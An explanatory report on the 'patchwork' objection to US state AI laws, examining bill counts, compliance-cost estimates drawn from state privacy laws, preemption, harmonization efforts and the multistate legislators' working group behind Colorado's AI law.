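# The patchwork objection to state AI regulation and efforts to harmonize state laws

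## What the patchwork objection says and what state laws hedge against

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence. Congress has passed a few narrow measures, and state legislatures have written most of the other rules that AI companies must follow. Technology companies, their trade associations and the Trump administration raise the patchwork objection, which holds that the differences among state laws together cost more than the laws are worth, so one national rule, or none, should replace them. Some state legislators have responded by trying to make their laws alike, and others defend the laws as insurance against federal failure.

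### How a state reaches a national product

A state can regulate almost anything that affects its residents' health, safety or commerce, unless the Constitution or a federal statute prevents it. A Texas firm that offers a chatbot to Californians has to follow California's chatbot law for those users, much as an Ohio food company has to follow California's labeling rules for the jars it sells there. The firm can leave the state, build a separate version for it, or apply that state's rule everywhere. For software, applying the rule everywhere is often cheapest, so one large state can shape a product for the whole country. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, notes that California has done this in fields from the environment to consumer protection, often enough that the pattern is called the "California Effect".

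Congress can end the patchwork through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) calls preemption a normal part of American life and says the real dispute is over how broadly Congress words it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, accusing some of them of regulating "beyond State borders". But as the law firm Loeb & Loeb pointed out in *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026), an executive order cannot itself invalidate a state statute. It can still influence enforcement and make legislators nervous.

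How much room preemption leaves the states depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require more, and many do. A ceiling forbids them to require more, even where the federal rule is weak. As an example of a floor, Hayden cites a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that leaves states free to enact stronger protections for children and consumers. A House discussion draft of June 2026 is closer to a ceiling. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), it would turn the approach of three states into a single federal framework and preempt other state law.

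### What the bill counts include

Opponents of state regulation often cite the number of bills. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained in March 2026 of states going in "fifty different directions" and mentioned 1,200 bills. States do introduce about that many in a year, but most fail, and most of those that pass impose no requirements on AI companies.

The tracking service MultiState counted 1,208 AI bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws the year before. According to its review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, 67 of the 144 laws restrict deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), 27 contain no mandate (for instance, they set up a study task force), and 22 bind only public bodies, such as police forces that write reports with AI. The patchwork objection is about laws like the other 28, about one for every 43 bills, which impose specific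 duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Most of these 28 apply to only one industry or one use.

Other counts are narrower. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, found 210 bills that could affect private firms across 42 states, and about 9 percent of them became law. It left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law and most spending measures. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 private-sector bills in the same year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The total for 2025 is therefore 210, 589 or 1,208, depending on which bills are counted.

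*AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) gives the National Conference's totals for 2026 as 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted. Comparing 280 with MultiState's 144 doesn't show that state lawmaking doubled, because different organizations compiled the two figures. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) used one method for both years and found a slight slowdown, from 121 AI laws by July 1, 2025, to 109 by the same date in 2026. The number of states that had enacted any fell from 39 to 29. A July count misses much of California's AI legislation, which passes at the end of August. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a late batch that affects employers, advertisers, healthcare providers, AI developers and attorneys.

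Two counts put the number of state laws that bind AI companies in the dozens. Hayden reviewed 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found 33, in 12 states, with rules specific to developers or deployers (the firms that put someone else's AI to use). The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 laws in 14 states over the same three years. MultiState found more than that in 2025 alone, so deciding which laws to count takes a good deal of judgment.

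Hayden concludes too quickly that this hardly amounts to a dangerous patchwork, since four or five strict laws from large states are enough to cause a national company problems. Its legal staff also has to follow the 1,500 bills while they are pending, because nobody knows in advance which ones will pass. The number of bills introduced is therefore fair evidence of monitoring costs but poor evidence of compliance costs.

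### The objection at full strength

The newest industry statement is *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), released by the Computer & Communications Industry Association on December 1, 2026. It describes companies facing different definitions, obligations and enforcement standards in each state, which raises their costs and creates legal uncertainty. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, gives the example of a startup with customers in twelve states, which may have to follow a dozen sets of rules. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that the president considers a patchwork of state rules too great a risk in the race with China.

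Several complaints travel together here, and they do not stand or fall together.

Keeping track of what the law is puts a burden on firms, and Colorado is the clearest example. The state passed a broad law in 2024 on AI in high-stakes decisions such as hiring and lending, postponed it, and then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The replacement drops the risk-management programs and impact assessments that the original required. Firms that prepared early therefore did some unnecessary work that firms that waited avoided.

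Another complaint is duplicated paperwork, when several states require much the same document, each in its own format and by its own deadline. A more serious complaint is that states will impose conflicting requirements, so that complying with one means violating another.

Small firms have their own complaint, because much of the expense of compliance is fixed. A lawyer takes as long to read a statute for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. Engine also worries that even rules for the largest developers will burden the startups that build on their models. This is possible, but only indirectly, through the developers' prices or terms, because the laws in question put their duties on the developers.

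The last complaint is about democracy more than money. If companies apply California's rule everywhere, people in Ohio live under a law written by legislators they could not vote for. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects something close to this for the most advanced AI, with many developers following the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. This is a serious point, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a dozen rulebooks when both are made about the same law, because a company that follows one state's rule nationwide has only one rulebook. Critics can still make the two complaints about different laws.

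### Three kinds of difference

Whether a difference between two laws is a nuisance or a trap depends on what a company would have to do to obey both.

Some duties merely repeat each other. California and New York both require developers of frontier models (in these laws, foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report critical safety incidents, so a developer may have to report the same incident separately to two offices.

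Other duties are similar across states but differ in strictness. Several states require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine. The tracker by Gluck and Fryc (2026) lists one signed law that requires reminders every three hours and a Washington law that requires them every hour in some cases. A chatbot that gives the reminder every hour satisfies both.

Some duties also conflict. If one state ordered chatbot companies to keep every conversation with a minor for two years, as evidence, and another ordered them to delete such conversations after thirty days, no single policy would satisfy both.

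Only contradictory requirements can make compliance impossible; repetition and unequal strictness make it more expensive. Even when requirements contradict each other, the company may still be able to comply by sorting its users by state and keeping one group's records while deleting the other's. It cannot comply when the product can't be varied by state, as with contradictory rules about how to train a model that the company trains once for the whole country.

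Engine's survey of the 2026 session names several dozen bills and laws on chatbots, deepfakes, training data, health insurance and workplace tools. A firm could obey any two of them at once. This doesn't prove that no state laws conflict, but Engine had every reason to mention any that did.

Following the strictest state law can still be a severe burden. Engine describes a Tennessee law, SB 1493, that makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. A company can technically comply with this law and every other state's by not building the product. So the absence of true contradictions between state laws doesn't settle the dispute in the states' favor, because the cost of compliance is still at issue.

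The chatbot laws also show why observers can read the same statutes and disagree about whether a patchwork exists. Brennen counted 14 new companion-chatbot laws by July 2026 and found that most build on the ones California and New York passed in 2025, with warnings that the chatbot is not human and safeguards around self-harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) calls the same field "increasingly fragmented". Both descriptions are fair, because the laws share a core but differ on details such as age verification and parental oversight, where Republican-backed bills tend to be stricter.

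### The hedge, and ways of making laws alike

The argument for accepting these costs, which may be called the state hedge, is that state laws provide insurance in case federal AI safeguards are absent, weak or reversed. Congress had not passed a general AI law by mid-2026, and in 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Kohler recounts that when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he still defended the state's right to act alone, "especially absent federal action by Congress".

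State AI laws act as insurance against inadequate federal safeguards. Companies bear the compliance costs first and pass some of them on. If federal safeguards turn out to be sound, much of that spending will look redundant. In these terms, the patchwork objection is that the insurance costs too much for the protection it provides. That protection deserves as much scrutiny as the cost. A deepfake statute or a study commission does nothing about a model that helps someone build a weapon, and by the summer of 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that require safety frameworks from frontier developers. States would keep this insurance under a federal minimum standard, but would lose it under a federal standard they could not exceed, at least for the subjects that standard covers.

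Harmonization means making the laws of different states alike in text, definitions or accepted proof of compliance. It is meant to reduce the burden of complying with differing laws while keeping the protection they provide. The simplest way to harmonize is to copy another state's law. *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the industry group CCIA, observed that legislators often "borrow or mimic" other states' bills. Copying text makes the laws equally strict, but a company may still have to file the same report twice. States can also copy only part of a law. Connecticut took whistleblower protections from the California and New York model but left out its risk assessments and incident reports.

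States can share definitions while differing on duties. A company then has to work out only once whether the laws cover it, which saves legal work even where the obligations differ. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reads the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as going further, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations.

Under mutual recognition, one state accepts proof that a company has complied with another state's law, much as states honor each other's driver's licenses, so the company avoids duplicate filings. A federal-equivalence clause does the same with a federal standard. Montana's SB 212 requires a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls, and Gluck and colleagues note that a plan prepared under federal requirements can count as compliance. Such a clause spares the company a second plan, but it also makes the state's protection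 depend on the quality of the federal standard, even though the state law was meant as a hedge against weak federal protection.

Any of these methods can make two laws more alike by strengthening the weaker one or weakening the stronger one. Evaluating each attempt therefore means asking whether it removed a cost that companies really bore and how much protection the state gave up to remove it.

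## What compliance across states costs: privacy law and early AI estimates

Most state AI laws are too new for anyone to know what companies spend on complying with several of them at once. State privacy laws have a longer record. California passed the first broad consumer privacy act in 2018, and about twenty states have followed. Companies raised the patchwork objection against those laws well before they raised it against AI laws. In 2022, a think tank estimated the cost of the privacy patchwork, so readers can compare its forecast with what the states then did.

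### Regulation and divergence

Estimates of compliance costs usually combine expenses that have different causes and remedies. The cost of regulation is what a company would spend under one national law with the same duties. The cost of divergence is the extra amount it spends because state laws differ. Companies also pay to repeat paperwork for each state, even when the laws are identical.

Suppose a software company sells in ten states, using invented numbers for its costs. Its compliance program costs $100,000 to build, including the filing for one state. Each additional state's filing costs $3,000. If the laws differ, the company spends another $7,000 per additional state for its lawyers and engineers to find the differences and adjust to them.

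| Legal situation | Company's total cost |
|---|---|
| One national law | $100,000 |
| Ten identical state laws, with ten filings | $127,000 |
| Ten differing state laws | $190,000 |
| One national law with fewer duties | $60,000 |

Regulation accounts for $100,000 of the $190,000, repeated filings for $27,000, and differences between the state laws for $63,000. The states could save the company $63,000 by copying each other's text, and another $27,000 by accepting each other's filings. An equally strict national law would save the same $90,000. The weaker national law saves $130,000, but $40,000 of that comes from dropping duties, not from uniformity.

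The result could be very different with other numbers. If every state's law required a separate data system, the cost of divergence would far exceed all other compliance costs. An estimate supports the patchwork objection only if it separates the cost of divergence from those other costs, which the best-known estimate does not do.

### The trillion-dollar estimate

*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimates the cost to businesses if all fifty states passed privacy laws. It was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants a federal privacy law to replace the state ones. The headline figure is the out-of-state cost, meaning what each state's law would cost businesses based elsewhere. This would start at $98 billion a year, rise to $107 billion after five years and reach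 $112 billion by year fifteen. The total over the first ten years would be slightly more than $1 trillion. Firms with fewer than 50 workers would bear $20 billion to $23 billion of the annual out-of-state cost. The $1 trillion excludes what each state's law would cost businesses in that state, which the paper puts at $112 billion to $127 billion a year across all states.

Castro and colleagues gave each state one point for every privacy restriction it adopted between 2003 and 2021. They then added the counts of all other states, each multiplied by that state's share of national retail, finance and advertising, so California's laws count far more than South Dakota's. They multiplied this total by a measure of each industry's software spending per worker, because privacy rules matter more to an insurer than to a mine. Finally, they compared the resulting scores with industry earnings, controlling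 for the size of the state's economy, the year and the industry. One additional restriction was associated with 0.39 percent lower earnings.

The fifty-state forecast assumed three grades of law, with ten, four or two restrictions. It also assumed that 32 states would have laws within five years, 45 within ten and all fifty within fifteen, because states had adopted data-breach laws at that pace.

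The weak point is the treatment of other states' laws. In symbols, the score for a state is

own restrictions + the sum of (market share × restrictions) over all other states.

The fifty states' market shares add up to about one, so if every state passed the same law with four restrictions, a business in a state with 2 percent of the market would score 4 + 3.92, or 7.92. The formula therefore treats fifty identical laws as almost twice as costly as one, as if the software company in the example had to pay for a second compliance program. It does this regardless of what companies actually spend to comply with each additional law. Fifty laws with four restrictions each would get the same score even if all their definitions differed.

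Castro and colleagues argue that divergence is expensive because even small differences in definitions or scope force firms to hire lawyers and engineers for each state. This is plausible, but the model doesn't include those differences. They also acknowledge that it's impossible to tell from total earnings which kind of cost has changed.

The estimate's published standard error implies a 95 percent range of about 0.16 to 0.61 percent per restriction, which would put the ten-year total between roughly $430 billion and $1.6 trillion. The forecast for broad privacy laws also relies heavily on evidence from much narrower ones. Most of the statutes in the data are older laws about notifying people of data breaches, and by 2021 only California had a broad privacy act in force.

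The model calculates the small-business figure by giving small firms a share of the losses equal to their share of payroll, about a fifth. This assumes that small firms lose in proportion to their size. The figure therefore can't support the complaint that fixed costs hit them harder, though people often cite it for that.

ITIF's press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), presents the estimate as a comparison with a single federal law, but the study doesn't model a federal law. Assuming that a federal law would impose only the in-state costs yields the comparison, but it also requires accepting the doubling built into the formula. The law that ITIF wanted Congress to pass would also not limit how much data companies collect or give individuals a right to sue, so some of the savings would come from lighter rules, as with the $60,000 law in the table.

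ITIF (2019) estimated that a strict federal privacy law would cost about $122 billion a year. About $104 billion of that came from companies having less data to use and less effective advertising. A single federal law would not vary between states, so by ITIF's estimates, most of the cost of strict privacy rules would remain under a uniform national standard.

Supporters of federal action have nonetheless cited the figure, and so have others. *A Federalism Opportunity in a Congressional Failure* (Kolas, 2023), a brief for Ohio's Buckeye Institute on how the states could fix the patchwork themselves, cites the ITIF study.

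### California's $55 billion

Castro and colleagues checked their model against an official cost estimate for California's 2018 act. The model put the act's cost to businesses inside California at $46 billion a year. The official figure was $55 billion, which they also described as annual, and they took the similarity as a sign that the model was accurate.

The original study estimated an initial cost rather than an annual one. Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, written for the state's attorney general, put initial compliance at about $55 billion and said it would make up the vast majority of compliance efforts. The California Department of Finance (2019), in its comments on the study, likewise described a one-time cost of $50,000 to over $2 million per firm. Spread over ten years, $55 billion is $5.5 billion a year, about an eighth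 of the model's figure. The ITIF figure also includes lost output, while the official one covers only compliance. Because of these differences, the closeness of the ITIF figure to $55 billion is not evidence that the model works.

Roland-Holst and colleagues call the $55 billion a back-of-the-envelope figure. They assumed that 75 percent of California's businesses, about 570,000 firms, would have to comply. They assigned a compliance cost of $50,000 to each firm with fewer than 20 employees, $100,000 to those with 20 to 100, $450,000 to those with 100 to 500, and $2 million to the largest. These amounts came from a survey sent only to companies with more than 500 employees, though nearly 99 percent of California businesses are smaller than that. The researchers therefore treat the total as an upper bound.

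Both assumptions greatly affect the estimate. The largest firms account for just under $20 billion of the $55 billion total, so most of the cost falls on firms of sizes the survey did not cover. The study's lower estimate of the number of firms covered by the act is 15,643, which counts only those with revenue above $25 million. With the same costs per firm, the total would be about $22 billion.

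The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* argued that real costs were higher than the official study estimated and that the benefits were too small to make up for them. It added $16.5 billion over the next decade to the study's $55 billion. In the study, however, the $55 billion already includes initial costs from both the act and the attorney general's regulations, and $16.5 billion is the top of a range, starting at $467 million, for the cost of the regulations alone.

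Even if accurate, the figure doesn't measure the cost of a patchwork, because it covers one state's law and leaves out companies based elsewhere. The study does offer limited evidence about overlapping laws. Many of the companies surveyed already had to follow the European Union's privacy regulation, and 83 percent of those expected to reuse some of that work for California. Roland-Holst and colleagues added that the companies could not reuse all of it, because the two laws differ. This suggests that complying with a second, similar law adds costs, but much lower ones than starting from scratch.

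### What the states did

Fewer states passed privacy laws than the forecast assumed, and the laws they passed were more alike. The forecast assumed that 32 states would act within five years. Four and a half years later, in June 2026, ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026) compared 21 broad state laws, leaving out Florida's, which covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

ITIF counts 19 of the 21 laws as sharing one definition of personal data, although its table shows different wording for Oregon. All 21 exclude publicly available data and data that companies have stripped of identifying details. All let consumers see, move and delete their data. All but Iowa's and Utah's also let consumers correct their data and opt out of profiling for significant decisions, such as those on loans or jobs.

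A company can handle most of the remaining differences by following the stricter rule. Eighteen states require consent before a company uses sensitive data, while California, Iowa and Utah let it proceed until the consumer objects. A company that asks for consent everywhere loses some data that those three states would have let it use. Several states add categories to the list of sensitive data, such as transgender status or status as a crime victim, and a company can protect every category that any state lists. ITIF still calls the patchwork unworkable in the long term, and it is right that someone has to find all these variations and keep up with them.

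Axios reported in September 2024 that some companies had found the state-by-state system less difficult than they expected. Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum said that most companies could build one compliance operation to cover the variations, but he warned that Maryland's new law, which restricts data collection more tightly, could lead to much greater divergence. Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, said compliance "isn't too difficult" when states copy each other's bills. His remark carries some weight because his members would gain from the opposite conclusion. These are all impressions, however, and none includes a dollar figure.

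States harmonized much of their privacy laws without Congress in about five years. Lawmakers continued to compare drafts when they turned to AI, and a multistate AI group grew out of the privacy work.

### The price of the template

Consumer groups accept that the state laws are alike but object to the role industry lobbyists played in making them so. *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), by the privacy research center EPIC and the consumer advocacy group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, traces the common text to Washington State. Lobbyists for Amazon, Comcast, Microsoft and others pushed to weaken a privacy bill there in 2019. The bill failed, but Virginia passed a law on the same model in 2021, after an Amazon lobbyist gave the text to the law's sponsor. Kentucky, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah adopted versions of Virginia's law. Connecticut's 2022 law added some protections, notably a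 browser setting that opts users out automatically, and lobbyists then promoted that version in Democratic-led states.

Other accounts give the same outline. Issue One's *Laboratories of Capture* also reports that an Amazon lobbyist drafted the Virginia bill. In January 2026, Crenshaw (2026), a senior vice president at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, praised the "Consensus Privacy Approach pioneered in Virginia" and described California and Maryland as outliers. Industry and its critics largely agree on where the consensus came from but disagree about whether it is good.

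Lobbyists also used uniformity as an argument. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund quote a 2024 letter in which the trade group TechNet warned a Minnesota legislator that each new concept or changed definition could significantly raise compliance costs. Maryland Senator Sara Love testified that an industry coalition had sent back her bill with edits to make it match Virginia's or Delaware's law. Kentucky Senator Whitney Westerfield, a Republican, said everyone had told him to follow Virginia, but nobody could explain why. The news site The Markup found 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for large tech companies and their associations in 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and 2022.

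The groups graded the 19 state laws that existed at the end of 2024:

| Grade | States |
|---|---|
| B | California, Maryland |
| C | Colorado, New Jersey, Minnesota, Oregon, Delaware |
| D | Connecticut, New Hampshire, Montana |
| F | Rhode Island, Texas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Indiana, Virginia, Utah, Tennessee, Iowa |

That makes nine failing grades, although EPIC's press release, *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025), reports eight. California scored 69 points and Virginia 11. The ITIF forecast had put both in its strictest class, with ten restrictions each, which shows how little one can learn about a law by counting its restrictions.

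The grades reflect what these groups want from a privacy law, above all firm limits on data collection and a right for individuals to sue. ITIF opposes both and would presumably have graded the states in roughly the reverse order. But Solove, writing as a scholar of privacy law rather than for an advocacy group, also says in *State Consumer Privacy Laws Are Being Corrupted by Lobbying* that he would give most of the laws Ds or Fs.

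Virginia's act let companies collect whatever data they liked as long as they disclosed the collection in a privacy policy. Consumers who wanted their data deleted had to ask each company that held it, and there might be hundreds. State privacy laws like Virginia's were cheap to follow in many states at once partly because each required little.

Matching text also created a new obstacle to stricter laws. Once most states share a definition, a state that improves it becomes an outlier, and opponents can present the improvement as a compliance cost. In a public comment to Vermont lawmakers in May, Lenz (2026) objected to a broader definition of de-identified data partly because other states didn't use it, an objection that would apply to any change, sensible or not. Lenz also objected on the merits, arguing that the bill would hold ordinary businesses to a healthcare standard.

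Still, the template hasn't stopped states from changing their laws. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, told Congress in 2026 that Maryland had banned the sale of all sensitive data, and that Virginia, Connecticut and Oregon had banned the sale of some kinds. Twelve states now require companies to honor a browser's opt-out signal. Fitzgerald points out that browsers and websites have already built the technology, so a company that recognizes the signal for one state can recognize it for the others. The opt-out requirement has therefore increased protection in all twelve states while adding little divergence between their laws.

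### Estimates for AI laws

Estimates of compliance costs for AI rest on less evidence than those for privacy, and people who cite them tend to treat the cost of regulation in general as the added cost of complying with differing state laws.

The most frequently cited survey comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the patchwork. According to TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*, the Chamber and Teneo Research surveyed 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025. Sixty-five percent worried about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws, up 14 points from 2024. The survey did address differences among state laws, but it measured worry, and a firm can worry about laws that don't apply to it or that it has never read. CIO Dive says the question covered state laws on privacy, AI and technology, while Crenshaw,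 writing for the Chamber, says the 65 percent were concerned about conflicting AI laws. If CIO Dive's description is right, part of the worry was about privacy law.

ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for app developers, warns of an increasingly complex regulatory landscape and cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17 percent of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. But the study examined a single set of rules for the whole EU, so its figure reflects the cost of regulation itself, not the added cost of laws that differ between states. Taken at face value, it suggests that a single national law can be expensive too.

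California has produced the most detailed official numbers. In 2024 its privacy agency proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions about people, and published an economic study by Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. A critique that the state's chamber of commerce hosts, CalChamber (2024), breaks down the $3.5 billion that the study expected businesses to pay in the first year:

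| Part of the draft rules | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.1 billion |
| Automated decisions (notices and opt-outs) | $0.8 billion |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $0.4 billion |
| Risk assessments | $0.2 billion |

Less than a quarter of the total concerns automated decisions. The figures cover wages and payments to contractors, and according to the critique, they are too low. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected businesses to gain $1.5 billion in 2027 and an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years, entirely from less cybercrime. It found no reliable way to estimate the dollar value of the benefits to consumers.

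Crenshaw argues against the patchwork by citing a cost of over half a billion dollars for the California agency's rule on algorithms. That figure covers one state's rule, and Californian companies would pay about as much if Congress enacted the same rule nationally. Multiplying it by the number of states that might copy the rule would overstate the total, because a company that has built an opt-out for California doesn't have to design it again for Oregon.

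*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, a more skeptical piece from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls compliance estimates for AI "notoriously unreliable." As an alternative, its author prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours companies would need for California's new privacy provisions and for a federal rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The answers may be a useful check on official assumptions, but they aren't records of actual spending. Because the exercise considered one state rule and one federal rule separately, it doesn't measure the cost of differences between state laws.

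*America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, argues that large companies can absorb fragmentation as a cost of doing business, while for startups it is an insurmountable barrier to entry. This is the most important claim for startups, and it rests more on reasoning than on the figures above. The point about large companies fits what Axios heard about privacy. The point about startups is plausible where a small firm is subject to many laws, but several privacy laws exempt small businesses or apply only above a certain volume of data, and the frontier AI laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

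To measure the cost of divergence, a researcher would have to find out how much the second, fifth and tenth states added to a company's costs, and how much of each increase came from differences in the law. The privacy record suggests that these increases shrink quickly when states base their laws on the same text. That record is a weaker guide to AI laws as a whole, because privacy laws all regulate the same activity, while hiring tools, companion chatbots and frontier models fall under quite different statutes. A company that offers all three would get limited use from a single compliance template, but it would also need three compliance programs under federal law if Congress regulated each product separately.

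## The legislators' working group and model bills

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, had helped align the states' privacy laws and tried to do the same for AI. He was the lead sponsor of Connecticut's 2022 privacy law and led a group of legislators from different states who compared their privacy bills. In May 2023 he was planning a similar group on AI. According to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, he had heard "loud and clear" from the technology industry that it didn't like a patchwork, and he thought states could agree on concepts and definitions early while still tailoring their own bills.

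### Two hundred legislators and no official text

More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September. In October, Axios reported that about 90 legislators and staff from roughly 30 states were meeting every two weeks to write a bill template that any state could start from. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that gets over 90 percent of its money from the private sector, organized the meetings. In October 2024, the forum announced the public launch of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which by then had over 200 members from more than 45 states.

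Ten lawmakers, seven Democrats and three Republicans, ran the group with an official from California's privacy agency. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, sessions with outside experts alternated with closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff, and participants kept the details of both private. Members could release model bills on their own initiative, but neither the group nor its steering committee endorsed any. This probably made it easier for Republicans and Democrats to work together, but it also meant that states had no official text to adopt and could only borrow from other members' bills.

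In December 2024, IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, published an open letter from 62 legislators in 32 states. The legislators wanted AI policy to build on strong privacy laws. They also wanted consumers to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and humans to be able to oversee important decisions. They promised to release draft model bills by early January and to collect comments in online sessions. Every lawmaker on the steering committee signed except Fiona McFarland, a Florida Republican.

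The signers listed Colorado's new AI law among the year's achievements, but their shared principles were modest and omitted the law's most burdensome duties, such as written assessments of each system's risks.

### What the template required

The bills that members borrowed from one another were mostly automated-decision bills, which cover AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or housing. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the framework these bills shared. The framework's main purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system disadvantages people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait.

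The framework divides responsibility between a system's developers and its deployers. Developers usually can't see how a bank or employer uses their system, and those deployers may know little about how it was trained. The bills therefore required developers to test their systems and give deployers documentation about them. Deployers had to run a risk-management program and carry out impact assessments, which are written reviews of what a system is for, whom it might harm and how the deployer will prevent that harm.

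People affected by a decision would get notice that AI was involved and an explanation of the outcome. They could correct wrong information about themselves and either appeal the decision or opt out of automated decisions. The state attorney general would enforce the law.

Legislators largely agreed on the definition of AI, which they took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and on the list of decisions to cover. They had much more trouble deciding how large a part a system must play in a decision before the law applies. Some drafts covered any tool that facilitates a decision, while others covered only a tool that is the "controlling factor". In 2024, Connecticut's SB 2 introduced "substantial factor" as a compromise, and Colorado defined the term as AI output that assists in making a decision and can alter the outcome.

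Suppose an employer's software scores every job applicant, and a recruiter sees the score, reads the application and decides whom to interview. The software facilitates the decision, and it is also a substantial factor because a low score could turn the recruiter against an applicant. But the employer can argue that the recruiter controls the decision, so a law limited to controlling factors might not apply.

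According to Rice and colleagues, neither side was happy with the compromise. Companies feared that loose wording would cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools, while civil rights groups feared that a company could escape a tightly worded law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

New York City's law on hiring software gives some support to the second fear. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits and 13 notices. An employer that considers its tool outside the definition has nothing to publish, so these numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. They show that a law written to cover a common practice can produce very little disclosure.

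### The company draft

Workday, which sells human-resources software to more than half of the Fortune 500, had its own model bill. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a confidential copy with bills introduced in early 2024 and found closely matching language in California, Illinois, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and Washington State. The matching language included the provision limiting coverage to tools built or modified to be the controlling factor in a decision. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, so some of the text may have spread from one legislature to another.

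A Workday executive also presented the company's ideas to the working group on March 1, 2024, and Maroney confirmed he had considered the model bill after Workday sent it to him. Workday's lobbyist, Chandler Morse, told Maryland lawmakers that they needed a common model so that regulation "doesn't collapse under its own weight." Clyde Shavers, who sponsored the Washington bill, likewise said he wanted to spare companies from conflicting laws.

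Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that the controlling-factor clause was "a loophole that swallows the entire law." A company could decide for itself that its tool was not the controlling factor and then not tell workers that it used one. Critics also objected that companies would assess their own systems without an outside audit and that workers could not sue. Workday answered that impact assessments are a well-tested tool and that the law should distinguish decisions AI controls from those an informed person makes with AI's help.

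That distinction is reasonable, but the clause gave outsiders no good way to check which kind of decision a company was making. Workday also had a direct interest in how those decisions were classified, because a job applicant was suing it in a proposed class action over alleged discrimination by its hiring software. Workday called the claim meritless.

None of the six bills became law, and Workday's influence on the wording didn't last. California's sponsor had quoted Morse in her press release, but Pluribus News later reported that Workday had withdrawn its endorsement of her bill, AB 2930, because of amendments. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, compared the text of 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 and found far fewer bills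 resembling Workday's model in 2025 than in 2024. The study didn't cover bills from later in 2025, though most legislatures start work in January.

Pham and colleagues also found a handful of bills each year that resembled a stricter model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Labor and consumer groups were working on other models. The Communications Workers of America's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) lists projects by an AFL-CIO committee and the UC Berkeley Labor Center, as well as a Consumer Reports model meant to improve on Colorado's 2024 law. A legislator looking for a ready-made bill could choose among several with different aims.

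### Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia

Maroney's SB 2 failed in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. But it became the model for Colorado's SB 24-205, which Robert Rodriguez, another member of the steering committee, got through his legislature that spring. Colorado was the first state to enact the full template.

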